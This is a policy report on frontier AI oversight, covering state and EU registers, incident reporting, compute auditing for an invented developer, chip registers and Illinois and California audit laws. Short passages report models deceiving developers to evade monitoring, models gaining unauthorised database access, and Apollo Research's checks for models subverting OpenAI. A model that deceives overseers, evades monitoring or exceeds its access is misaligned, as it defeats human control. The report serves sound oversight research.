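|---|---|---|---|---|
| **What goes on file** | The company | The model | The algorithm or public AI service | No register |
| **Trigger** | More than 10²⁶ operations and over $500 million in revenue | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | A public service that can shape opinion or mobilise people | Same thresholds as New York for the heaviest duties |
| **When to file** | Before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold or knowing the model will | Algorithms: ten working days after launch. Generative AI: before launch, in practice | Model reports: by the time of release |
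| **Updates** | Every two years and after material changes | No fixed renewal date | Algorithms: ten working days after a change | Yearly review of the safety framework |
| **What the public can see** | A list of filers, safety frameworks and model reports | A list of models with systemic risk | Filing numbers and basic descriptions | Safety frameworks and model reports |
| **Incident reports** | 72 hours, or 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Without undue delay | Illegal content, with no fixed deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger |
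| **Approval needed?** | No | No | In practice, for generative AI | No |

Illinois has passed a similar law that starts in 2027 and adds independent audits, and legislators in Michigan and Massachusetts have introduced similar bills. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, although the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI. Fewer of these laws require developers to register than to publish their frameworks.

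### Reporting incidents

A registration form describes a company on the day it files. The authority is supposed to learn from incident reports when something goes wrong after that.

New York gives a developer 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, starting when it determines that one has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must inform a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. California allows 15 days from discovery. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* applies California's reporting duty to all frontier developers, which matches the text of the state's law, SB 53. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) mentions only large ones.

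The definition of an incident matters more than whether the deadline is three days or fifteen. In New York, the theft of a frontier model, or loss of control over one, is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. Harm from a "catastrophic risk" also counts, but the Act defines that as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A model that deceives its developer to get round monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside tests designed to provoke it.

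Singer and colleagues report that models have already gained unauthorised access to external databases. Under the RAISE Act, a developer would have to report such a break-in only if it led to injury or met one of the other conditions. The developer also wouldn't have to report that a foreign intelligence service had copied its best model if nobody had yet been harmed. The EU's voluntary code of practice is stricter here, because developers who sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model, within five days.

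### A sample entry

Northmere AI is an invented company. It is incorporated in Delaware, had $900 million in revenue last year and rents a data centre in Quebec. The entry below combines New York's disclosure statement with the main fields that McKernon and colleagues propose.

| Field | Northmere's entry | Source of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Northmere AI Inc., also trading as Fathom | New York |
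| Offices | Seattle (head office), Manhattan | New York |
| Owners of 5% or more | Two founders (22% each), a pension fund (11%), a cloud company (9%) | New York |
| Contacts | Head of safety, general counsel, security duty officer | New York |
| Model | Fathom 3, closed, for general use and programming | 2024 proposal |
| Size | 1.2 trillion parameters | 2024 proposal |
| Training compute | 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, including fine-tuning | 2024 proposal |
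| Training data | 40 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) from web pages, licensed books and computer code | 2024 proposal |
| Hardware | 60,000 rented chips in Quebec | 2024 proposal |
| Tests | Biological weapons and hacking; all results below the company's own limits | 2024 proposal |
| Security | Encrypted storage; 40 employees can reach the full model | 2024 proposal |
| Monitoring | Automatic scans of customers' requests | 2024 proposal |

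If another developer discovered that models of this size help people make a dangerous virus, an official could see from this entry within minutes that Northmere had tested for biological weapons, and whom to ask for details. The compute is more than three times New York's threshold and 32 times the EU's. The figures for size, data and compute are roughly consistent with one another, so there is no obvious mistake. The entry also identifies a site in Quebec where someone other than Northmere has records of what happened. New York can't inspect that site, but it could ask the Canadian authorities to.

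The official can't tell from the entry whether the compute figure is true, because Northmere supplied all the numbers, and a company that wanted to hide part of a run could easily make them consistent. The official also can't tell whether Northmere is training a more powerful model somewhere else. "Below the company's own limits" may mean that the model is safe, that the limits are high or that the testers didn't try very hard. The entry would look the same if someone had copied the model last week.

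The register also can't show which developers haven't registered. To find them, officials need another source, such as a list of large data centres or of customers who buy a lot of computing time.

New York's fields cover only the first four rows. A journalist could find almost all of that information in a day, except perhaps the owners of a private company and the right telephone numbers.

### Paperwork

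New York's form is a trivial burden for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. A model register would take more work, but Hadfield argues that a competent developer should already know what it trained, on what data and with what test results. The developer may even benefit from keeping its entry up to date.

A more likely problem is that developers will file reports nobody reads. The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* points out that large developers must send California quarterly summaries of internal risks even when nothing has changed, and warns that this could become a formality that buries important information. New York also asks for summaries every three months, but lets a developer agree on a different reasonable schedule with DIGIT.

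Whether anyone reads the filings depends on staff, and New York is starting with very few. *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reports that DIGIT got its first full-time employee in September 2026. The state attorney general announced a separate enforcement unit in November and was still hiring for it. A new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will help DIGIT review safety frameworks. Hadfield considers building this expertise one of the main purposes of a register, so a government that collects filings without hiring people to study them gets little of the benefit.

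Duplication could become a larger burden, because a developer selling worldwide may have to describe the same model in different forms to regulators in the EU, New York, California and China. New York partly addresses this for incident reports by letting DIGIT accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal standard, provided that the developer sends it a copy. No comparable rule covers the EU's notification.

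### Trade secrets and the public

Northmere's competitors would like to know where its training data came from and how it built the model. A hostile government would be more interested in the registry entry on its security. A registry holding this information on every leading developer would also be a better target than any single company.

New York and California keep sensitive reports from the public. Incident reports and summaries of internal risks are exempt from New York's public records law, and DIGIT must limit access to the internal-use reports to authorised staff. California exempts incident reports from its records law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Developers can also black out trade secrets in the documents that New York makes them publish, if they describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

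New York can pass AI safety reports to other public bodies. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes sending them to other states through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. This could spare developers some duplicate filings and warn other states earlier, but more people would be able to leak a report.

New York's Act withholds the contact details in a disclosure statement from the published list, but it does not specially exempt the rest of the statement from the records law. This poses little risk while the form asks for names, addresses and owners. If DIGIT plans to ask about compute or data centres, it should first decide what it will keep secret, because companies would otherwise have to rely on the records law's general exemptions.

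Confidentiality makes it harder for outsiders to judge whether the system works. Starting in 2028, DIGIT will publish an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. But only a handful of companies train models of this size, so a report that hides which one had an accident may be too vague to be useful. Researchers and journalists will not be able to compare the companies' original incident reports with their public statements.

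Hadfield replies that a register exists to inform the government, as tax returns do, and that other laws can inform the public. New York informs both, because it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports as well as register. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) considers mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) objects that SB 53 has companies disclose what they intend to do without verifying that they do it. A confidential register has the same weakness if officials only store the filings, though officials are better placed than the public to ask for the missing evidence.

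### From registration to licensing

Many companies would accept registering basic details such as their address but worry that further obligations will follow, and registers in other industries give them some reason to. The American register of products containing nuclear material records what kind of licence each one needs. The EU requires chemical suppliers to register substances they make or import if the amount exceeds one tonne a year, and requires special authorisation for the most worrying ones. US laboratories that register to handle dangerous germs and toxins must also accept inspections and background checks.

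Spangler reports that Governor Hochul has already said New York could require safeguards such as a "kill switch". DIGIT probably can't impose one under the current Act. It can make rules to carry out the Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, but the Act gives it no express power to approve models or decide how companies build them. A legislature could add that power later, and a complete list of developers would make the power easier to use.

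McKernon and colleagues try to prevent this drift by ruling out licences and mandatory standards from the start. But they would also allow customers to use only registered models, which weakens the distinction between registration and licensing. If officials can suspend a registration because they consider a model too dangerous, the developer depends on their continued consent, much as it would under a revocable licence.

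Even with a power of suspension, a register differs from a licence because a company can sell its model unless officials find and defend a reason to stop it, rather than having to wait until they are satisfied. An authority with four employees and a hundred filings will therefore let nearly everything through under a register and hold nearly everything up under a licence. A legislature that wants registration without licensing can protect that difference by requiring the authority to accept every complete filing, listing the grounds for suspension in the law, and making a suspension expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it.

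## Measuring and checking the compute a developer uses

An auditor with the right records can often check a figure like Northmere's 3.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP by estimating training compute in two ways. The first uses the developer's records of the model's size and the amount of data it trained on. The second uses records from the company that owns the data centre, which show how many chips the developer used and for how long. The two estimates should roughly agree.

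### Two ways to estimate training compute

An auditor who knows the model's design can use this formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are words or parts of words. To predict one token, the chips use each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more operations. Northmere reported 1.2 trillion parameters and 40 trillion tokens, which gives 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP at about six operations per parameter per token. Fine-tuning could account for the remaining 0.3 × 10²⁶.

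The formula can mislead an auditor who doesn't know how the model works. Many large models, called mixtures of experts, use only some of their parameters for each token, and the formula should count only those. If Northmere's model used a tenth of its parameters for each token, the result would be 2.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well below New York's threshold.

An auditor who knows the hardware can use a different formula:

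training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Peak speed is the largest number of operations a chip can perform per second. It depends on how precisely the chip stores its numbers. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers and about twice as many on 8-bit ones, so an auditor has to find out which the developer used. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the training run achieves, which is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Time is the number of seconds the chips spent training.

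At 40% utilisation, a chip with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second performs 4 × 10¹⁴. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers, network and cooling, the cluster needs about 140 megawatts.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, in wide use in 2026, can perform up to about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at the same precision and draw roughly 2 kilowatts each on the same basis. The table compares them with the older chip, again at 40% utilisation.

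| | H100 | Blackwell |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-days for 10²⁶ FLOP | 2.9 million | 1.2 million |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 100,000 | 40,000 |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 80 megawatts |
| Chip-days for 10²⁵ FLOP | 290,000 | 120,000 |
| Chips needed to finish in 29 days | 10,000 | 4,000 |
| Power | 14 megawatts | 8 megawatts |

Regulators can find runs near New York's threshold much more easily than runs near the EU's threshold for systemic risk, because a site that draws 80 megawatts is more conspicuous than an ordinary data centre that draws 8. Each new generation of chips makes the smaller runs harder to notice. The EU also presumes that a model is general-purpose above a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A hundred H100s could reach that threshold in a month.

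The European Commission (2025) describes both methods in an annex to its guidelines and calls them "architecture-based" and "hardware-based". Providers may use either but must record how they made the estimate, which has to be accurate to within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That is a wide margin near a threshold. If a developer estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the true figure is 30% higher, the model has crossed 10²⁵.

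### A compute audit

Suppose New York doubts Northmere's figure, and the Canadian authorities agree to check it. Northmere tells them the run took 154 days on 60,000 rented H100 chips at 40% utilisation. The auditors have four kinds of evidence.

| Evidence | What it can prove | What it leaves open | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of chips | How many chips the site has, and of what type | Whether anyone used them | Government inspectors or an audit firm, on site |
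| Owner and cloud records | Who rented the chips, and for how long | Chips that the developer owns or rents elsewhere | A regulator or a financial auditor |
| Power data | How hard the site was working, and when | What it was computing | The electricity company or grid operator |
| Developer's logs | Which model the chips trained, and on how much data | Whether the developer altered or withheld any logs | Technical auditors with access to the developer's systems |

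The auditors begin by counting the chips and comparing their serial numbers with the owner's purchase records. They find 60,000, so the site is large enough for the run that Northmere described. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates such inspections as possible today, but they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring.

The next step is to check the bills. Cloud companies already record the type of chip, the hours of use and the network traffic to charge customers and detect fraud. In this example, the bills show that Northmere rented all 60,000 chips for 200 days, or 12 million chip-days, but the run it declared accounts for only about 9.2 million.

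The auditors can use the electricity meter to check whether the chips were working for the other 46 days. The site should draw about 84 megawatts at full load, and far less if the chips were idle. The meter is also useful because the electricity company has no stake in Northmere. The data centre's owner might have one, since Northmere's entry lists a cloud company with 9% of its shares.

An observer can't tell AI training from a climate simulation using power data alone. According to Ansari, no published study has measured how often an observer would confuse the two. Software that combines power use with network traffic and chip activity does better, and has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the users in that test were cooperative, and nobody has systematically tested the software against a customer who wants to disguise the work.

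Only the developer's logs connect the chips to a particular model. They record how many tokens the model processed and usually include copies of the model saved at intervals. Since the developer wrote the logs, auditors need a way to test them. In principle, they could start from one saved copy, repeat a short stretch of the training and check that the result matches the next copy. Ansari lists this method, known as proof of learning, among those that still need research before they could work on a frontier training run.

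The auditors then compare the totals. The estimate from Northmere's model and data is about 2.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP before fine-tuning, and the estimate from its declared chips and training time is about 3.2 × 10²⁶, so the two roughly agree. The 2.8 million unexplained chip-days would be enough for another 9.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the same utilisation, more than nine times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. But a 30% error in the 3.2 × 10²⁶ estimate would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so auditors who compared only the FLOP totals could dismiss the whole discrepancy as estimation error. They should also compare chip-days, because they can get those almost exactly from the bills.

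Most discrepancies probably have innocent explanations, such as training runs that failed and were restarted, researchers' experiments, or the use of the same chips to serve customers. The auditors would ask Northmere for the logs of failed runs and experiments and for its records of customers' requests. If none of these records explains why the meter stayed near 84 megawatts, the auditors would not have proved that Northmere trained a secret model, but they would know which chips to ask about and for which 46 days.

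Utilisation also needs checking. If Northmere really achieved 50%, the same chips would have performed 4.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP in the same 154 days, and the bills would not show it.

An audit like this happens after the run. Belfield suggests that auditors of the largest data centres should also receive continuous, anonymised reports of how customers use the chips, and that what inspectors find should match those reports. Auditors could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips that are supposed to be idle. A chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared run. The test would not reveal what the chip was working on.

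Before granting access to chips, cloud companies could also confirm that a developer has notified its government or an international body of its plan to train a highly capable model. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the UN Secretary-General but does not speak for the UN, describes this system in *Verification of Frontier AI* and considers it technically feasible. The board also recommends protecting whistleblowers, since an employee may know about a run at a site that no auditor has visited.

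### A register of chips and their owners

The auditors in Quebec can only examine the site they know about. If Northmere rents another 30,000 chips in Norway, the auditors won't find them in the Quebec records. Several proposals would address this with a register of advanced chips, like the ones governments keep for cars.

The manufacturer would give each chip an identifier that is hard to remove or forge, and enter it in the register. Buyer and seller would both confirm every sale, so a seller could not falsely claim to have sold chips. Cloud companies would record large rentals, and owners would report chips they had scrapped or lost. A refundable deposit on each chip would give owners a reason to keep their entries up to date. Someone who buys a single graphics card for video games would not have to register.

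Belfield would start with the identifiers and the register, and add random audits later to confirm that the chips are where their owners claim. Ansari thinks a register needs more engineering but no fundamental research. Fewer than two dozen factories could make the necessary chips in 2023, so a register would have few places to cover at the start of the supply chain. Finding the chips that manufacturers have already sold would be much harder. Governments may also object to foreigners seeing the register, because the location and size of their data centres could reveal military plans.

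The United States briefly had something closer to a register of clusters under the executive order of October 2023. Owners had to report clusters above 10²⁰ operations a second, and developers had to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A cluster with a peak of 10²⁰ operations a second would take 29 days to complete a run of that size at 40% utilisation. American cloud companies were also supposed to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models.

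President Trump revoked the order after fifteen months. Ansari regards the order as evidence that governments can run such a reporting system, but nobody found out how accurate the reports would be if companies had a reason to mislead. The order, the EU's rules and the UK's voluntary arrangements all lacked an independent technical way to verify the compute that developers report.

### Checks built into the hardware

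A tamper-resistant meter inside each chip could count operations without relying on the developer's records, but no such meter exists yet. Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level methods into four grades of readiness, and the table gives examples from each grade.

| Readiness | What it means | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Deployable now | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, site inspections |
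| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Software that checks a chip's location, chip registers, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Meters on the chip, proof that a declared run produced a given model, off-switches in the chip |
| Speculative | Only a concept | Training runs that start only after several governments have approved them cryptographically |

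Software can check a chip's location by measuring how quickly the chip responds to a message from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a quick response proves the chip is near the server. A few dozen servers around the world might be enough, at a cost of less than $1 million over several years. This would help with export controls and chip registers, but it wouldn't show what the chip is computing.

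Counting operations securely is harder. H100 chips contain counters that track operations and power use, but Nvidia built them to help engineers find faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its control software. Ansari cites an estimate that a secure version would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread through the world's data centres. If work began now, such meters would become common sometime between 2032 and the end of 2034. They may be difficult to impose by then. A few governments have the leverage to require new designs because chip manufacturing is concentrated, and Ansari expects that concentration to last until sometime between 2032 and 2036.

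The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes options that could arrive sooner. Data centres could add sealed power meters and network monitors to existing chips. These would detect tampering and report how much energy the chips used and how they communicated. They couldn't show what the chips were computing. Recent chips also support confidential computing, which lets a developer and an evaluator run an agreed test without the developer revealing its model or the evaluator revealing its questions. Ansari notes that the versions documented so far work on one chip at a time, while frontier training uses thousands.

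Expert estimates of what it would take to build hardware that rival states could trust range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the board's brief. Much of this disagreement probably depends on whom the hardware has to resist. A state can take a chip apart in a specialised laboratory or interfere with the factory. A company like Northmere is more likely to change some software, and could lose customers, auditors and lenders if caught. Ansari argues that hardware checks on a company only need to make cheating more expensive than complying, while checks on a state need to leave evidence of tampering that inspectors can find later.

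A regulator supervising companies can start with bills, meters and inspections without waiting for better chips. A treaty between the United States and China could not rely on those checks alone. Countries that import chips are unlikely to accept an off-switch that lets a foreign government shut down their data centres, but they might accept a device that only measures computing use.

### Why compute is an imperfect measure of risk

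Even if the auditors confirm all of Northmere's figures, the regulator knows only how much arithmetic went into the model, not what the model can do.

Governments use compute thresholds because a developer can predict its training compute before there is a model to test, and auditors can check the figure afterwards. Thresholds also exempt nearly all developers. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year each. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), commissioned by the state's governor, calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools".

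The best-known objection is that developers keep finding ways to do more with less compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post on an online forum, collects three estimates that put the gain at roughly three to four times a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests it could be ten times or more. At three times a year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years and fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ in the third. At ten times a year, the compute needed would fall to that threshold in one year.

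These estimates are uncertain. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Together they made it about 44 times more efficient, a little less than doubling each year. The runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, a ten-millionth of New York's threshold, and large models may have improved faster. But if data matters this much at the frontier too, two developers could train models of the same size for the same time and get very different results.

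Recent figures from OpenAI show how much a compute count can leave out. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and pretraining loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (November 2026) published the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

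One explanation for the improvement is that OpenAI resumed building larger models after two years of failing to, and applied two years of research at the same time. A forum user, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, considers this the leading explanation. If so, a compute audit would have detected the larger runs but not the accumulated research. OpenAI also measured the losses on a small sample of its own code, so the exact ratio may not hold elsewhere. Still, a regulator with only the FLOP figures could not have told how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

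Pretraining is also only one part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and the developer's software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general scale of capability, and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees the same pattern over a longer period, with little change in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later.

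A law can count the compute used for reinforcement learning if its drafters include it. The EU's definition of training compute covers pretraining, fine-tuning, the generation of artificial training data and other activities that improve a model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. But the compute has to contribute directly to changing the parameters, so a developer could argue that attempts it generated and discarded don't count. The formula based on parameters and tokens also fits reinforcement learning badly, because it assumes six operations per parameter for each token, while generating a token takes about two. Auditors would do better to count the chips used and the hours they ran.

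Compute used to run a model does not count toward training thresholds. If Northmere's model uses all its parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. If the model reasons for 100,000 tokens before answering, it uses a hundred times as much and may solve a problem that it would otherwise get wrong. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, driven by reasoning models, which work this way. A customer who pays for more computing time can therefore get more from a model than its developer saw in testing, without increasing the recorded training compute.

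Developers can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, a technique called distillation. The small model gains some of the large model's abilities with much less compute. The EU's definition should count the compute used to generate the answers, but that is hard to apply when the large model belongs to another company, or when the answers have circulated online for a year.

Some critics expect developers to move training out of large data centres, which would undermine both audits and compute thresholds. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers spread across continents and linked by ordinary internet connections. Training a model of that size on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²² FLOP, less than a thousandth of New York's threshold. Such training is still far below frontier scale, although the gap could close.

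### What to count instead

The compute used to train frontier models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research centre, recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it regularly. But efficiency gains reduce the compute needed for a given dangerous ability each year, which is a reason to lower the threshold.

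Whether a government should raise or lower a compute threshold over time depends on what the threshold is for. If the goal is to watch the few most advanced developers, the government should raise it as they build larger models. To catch every model able to help with a biological weapon, it would have to keep lowering the threshold until the rule covered universities and ordinary businesses, and by then it would do better to test models for that ability directly. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that lawmakers state their goal clearly and leave room to change what the threshold measures as well as its level.

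Governments could also count a developer's total compute, as well as the compute behind each model. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, challenges METR's estimate that AI caused 80% of the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Tadepalli finds that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra chips Anthropic probably devoted to experiments. In the model Tadepalli uses, doubling the compute for experiments makes software progress about 37% faster. None of those experiments has to come near 10²⁶ FLOP, so a threshold for single runs could miss them all.

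The compute total would include experiments, reinforcement learning and model use, and a developer couldn't reduce it by dividing its work among more models. It would also include a lot of harmless activity, such as serving customers, so it would be a poor measure of how dangerous any particular model is. But auditors can collect it from bills and meters without seeing the developer's research. Auditors in Quebec already have the total for one site, where Northmere used up to 12 million chip-days and declared a training run that needed 9.2 million.

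## Independent audits of developers

The compute auditors in Quebec can establish how many chips Northmere used and for how long, but not whether its model would help someone make a weapon, whether a thief could copy it, or whether the company keeps its own safety promises. Other auditors can investigate these questions, but they need much more access to the company.

### What there is to audit

An audit can examine a model, the security around it, how the company makes decisions, or whether the company's published claims are true. Northmere's registry entry gives an auditor a starting point for each. A model auditor could repeat the company's tests for biological weapons and hacking. A security auditor could check the access logs to see whether only 40 employees can reach the full model, and then try to break in. Only a governance audit would reveal whether the head of safety can delay a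 launch. If Northmere makes any of these claims public, an auditor can ask for the evidence behind them.

| Object of the audit | Standard | Access needed | Form of the finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The developer's limits on dangerous abilities, or specific claims about the model's behaviour | The model with and without its safeguards, versions saved during training, earlier test results | What the testers found, how hard they looked and what they couldn't rule out |
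| Security | General standards such as ISO 27001, and the developer's own commitments | Networks, access logs, buildings, permission to attempt a break-in | A certificate, or a confidential list of weaknesses |
| Governance | The law and the developer's safety framework | Minutes, internal messages, interviews with staff | Whether the company complied, and where it didn't |
| Published claims | Whether a statement is accurate and not misleading | Unredacted reports and the data behind them | Supported, unsupported or false |

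Some of these findings can be more definite than others. Minutes will usually show whether Northmere's safety committee met before a launch. A tester who fails to get a model to give instructions for making a virus has learned less, because a more skilled tester might succeed later.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, has split its current assessment of OpenAI's models into four claims. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them: training did not encourage the models to subvert OpenAI, strong tests do not provoke subversion, the models have not attempted it during internal use, and OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo can check the claim about internal use against records because it concerns past events. The claim about strong tests depends on how good those tests are.

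### One audit under Illinois law

Illinois is the first American state to require independent audits of frontier developers, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as New York.

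Northmere chooses its own auditor. Illinois keeps no list of approved firms, and no official has to approve the choice. The firm must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting people who understand the safety of frontier models, so a large accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither Northmere nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, which excludes the cloud company that owns 9% of Northmere. The rule might not exclude a firm that earns more from advising Northmere than from auditing it, because the Act does not define "financial interest". Northmere pays the auditor's fee but can't make it depend on the result.

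The audit covers one section of the Act. That section requires Northmere to follow its published safety framework, issue a report with each new model, send the state summaries of internal risks and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit is therefore mainly about governance and published claims. The auditor must look at security and model testing to the extent that Northmere makes promises about them in the framework, but does not have to test the model. The duties to report incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections, so the audit does not expressly cover them.

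The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of everything Northmere has published under the Act. These materials should include records of models that Northmere uses only internally, since the framework must address the risks of internal use. The Act does not mention interviewing staff or running the model, and Northmere could argue that neither is a "material". The Act also doesn't say who would settle that dispute. The auditor can describe in the report what information it did and didn't review.

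To protect its secrets, Northmere can make the auditors read documents on its premises, forbid them to take notes or copies, and require confidentiality. These rules make leaks less likely, but an auditor without notes would find it hard to defend a finding a year later.

Suppose Northmere commits in its framework to testing every model for biological weapons risks before its engineers use it widely within the company. The auditors find that engineers used one model for six weeks before anyone tested it. If the auditors consider this a material deviation, they must describe it in their report and explain why it happened. They must also assess Northmere's internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority, and disclose their own conflicts of interest. The lead auditor signs the report.

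Northmere receives the report first. Within 30 days it must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. It may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security, as long as it explains why. Officials can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows the same redactions, so they have no express right to see the full version. Northmere has to keep that version for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards, so the attorney general could presumably seek it in a lawsuit.

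The Act contains no procedure for contesting a finding. Northmere can argue with the auditors before they sign, write the published summary in its own words, and hire a different firm next year. The auditor cannot stop a release, but Northmere still has good reason to argue, because the attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework and would probably use the report as evidence.

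The law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois audits with those under the EU's Digital Services Act, which deals with disagreement more openly. A large online platform that receives anything less than a fully positive audit must say within a month what it will change and justify rejecting any recommendation. A similar rule in Illinois would have made Northmere respond in writing to the finding about its untested model.

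### Which audits are compulsory

California has started to regulate auditors without requiring developers to hire any. CIO Dive reported that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject in September 2026. The first creates a category of auditors called independent verification organisations. Under the enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for recognising them, but it does not have to recognise any by then. The agency must consult working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, so developers will help to write the criteria for their own auditors.

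Earlier versions of SB 813 gave developers a stronger reason to seek an audit. At first, a developer could have used its model's certificate as a defence if someone sued over an injury. A later version reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care, which the injured person could try to rebut. Under the final law, an audit is relevant to such a case but does not decide it.

The second law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to register. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" unless they are on the state's register. The term means an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. A team that tests a model for dangerous abilities when no law requires the test probably doesn't have to register.

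Registering is easy. An auditor pays a fee and supplies its contact details, any certifications it holds, its standard procedure and a description of its services in at most 500 words. The agency does not test its competence. The law then imposes several duties on registered auditors:

- They may not audit their own work.
- They may not assign anyone who had material responsibility for the audited subject at the client in the previous 12 months.
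- They must report any material gaps in the evidence or access they received.
- They must keep the documents that support their findings for ten years.

The duty to report gaps in access would be useful in Illinois, where a company can restrict what auditors copy or keep. But a California auditor gives its report to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. California can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the problem or contest the decision. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional standards.

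| Arrangement | What happens | Compulsory? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large developers hire an auditor every year | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Developers can hire a recognised verification organisation | No | Criteria due by 1 January 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register with the state | Yes, for auditors who check compliance with state law | From 1 January 2029 |
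| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI admit outside teams | No | Both companies made promises in September 2026 |

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act do not require independent audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to study licences for auditors and could consider a bill in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*.

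### Access by consent and access by right

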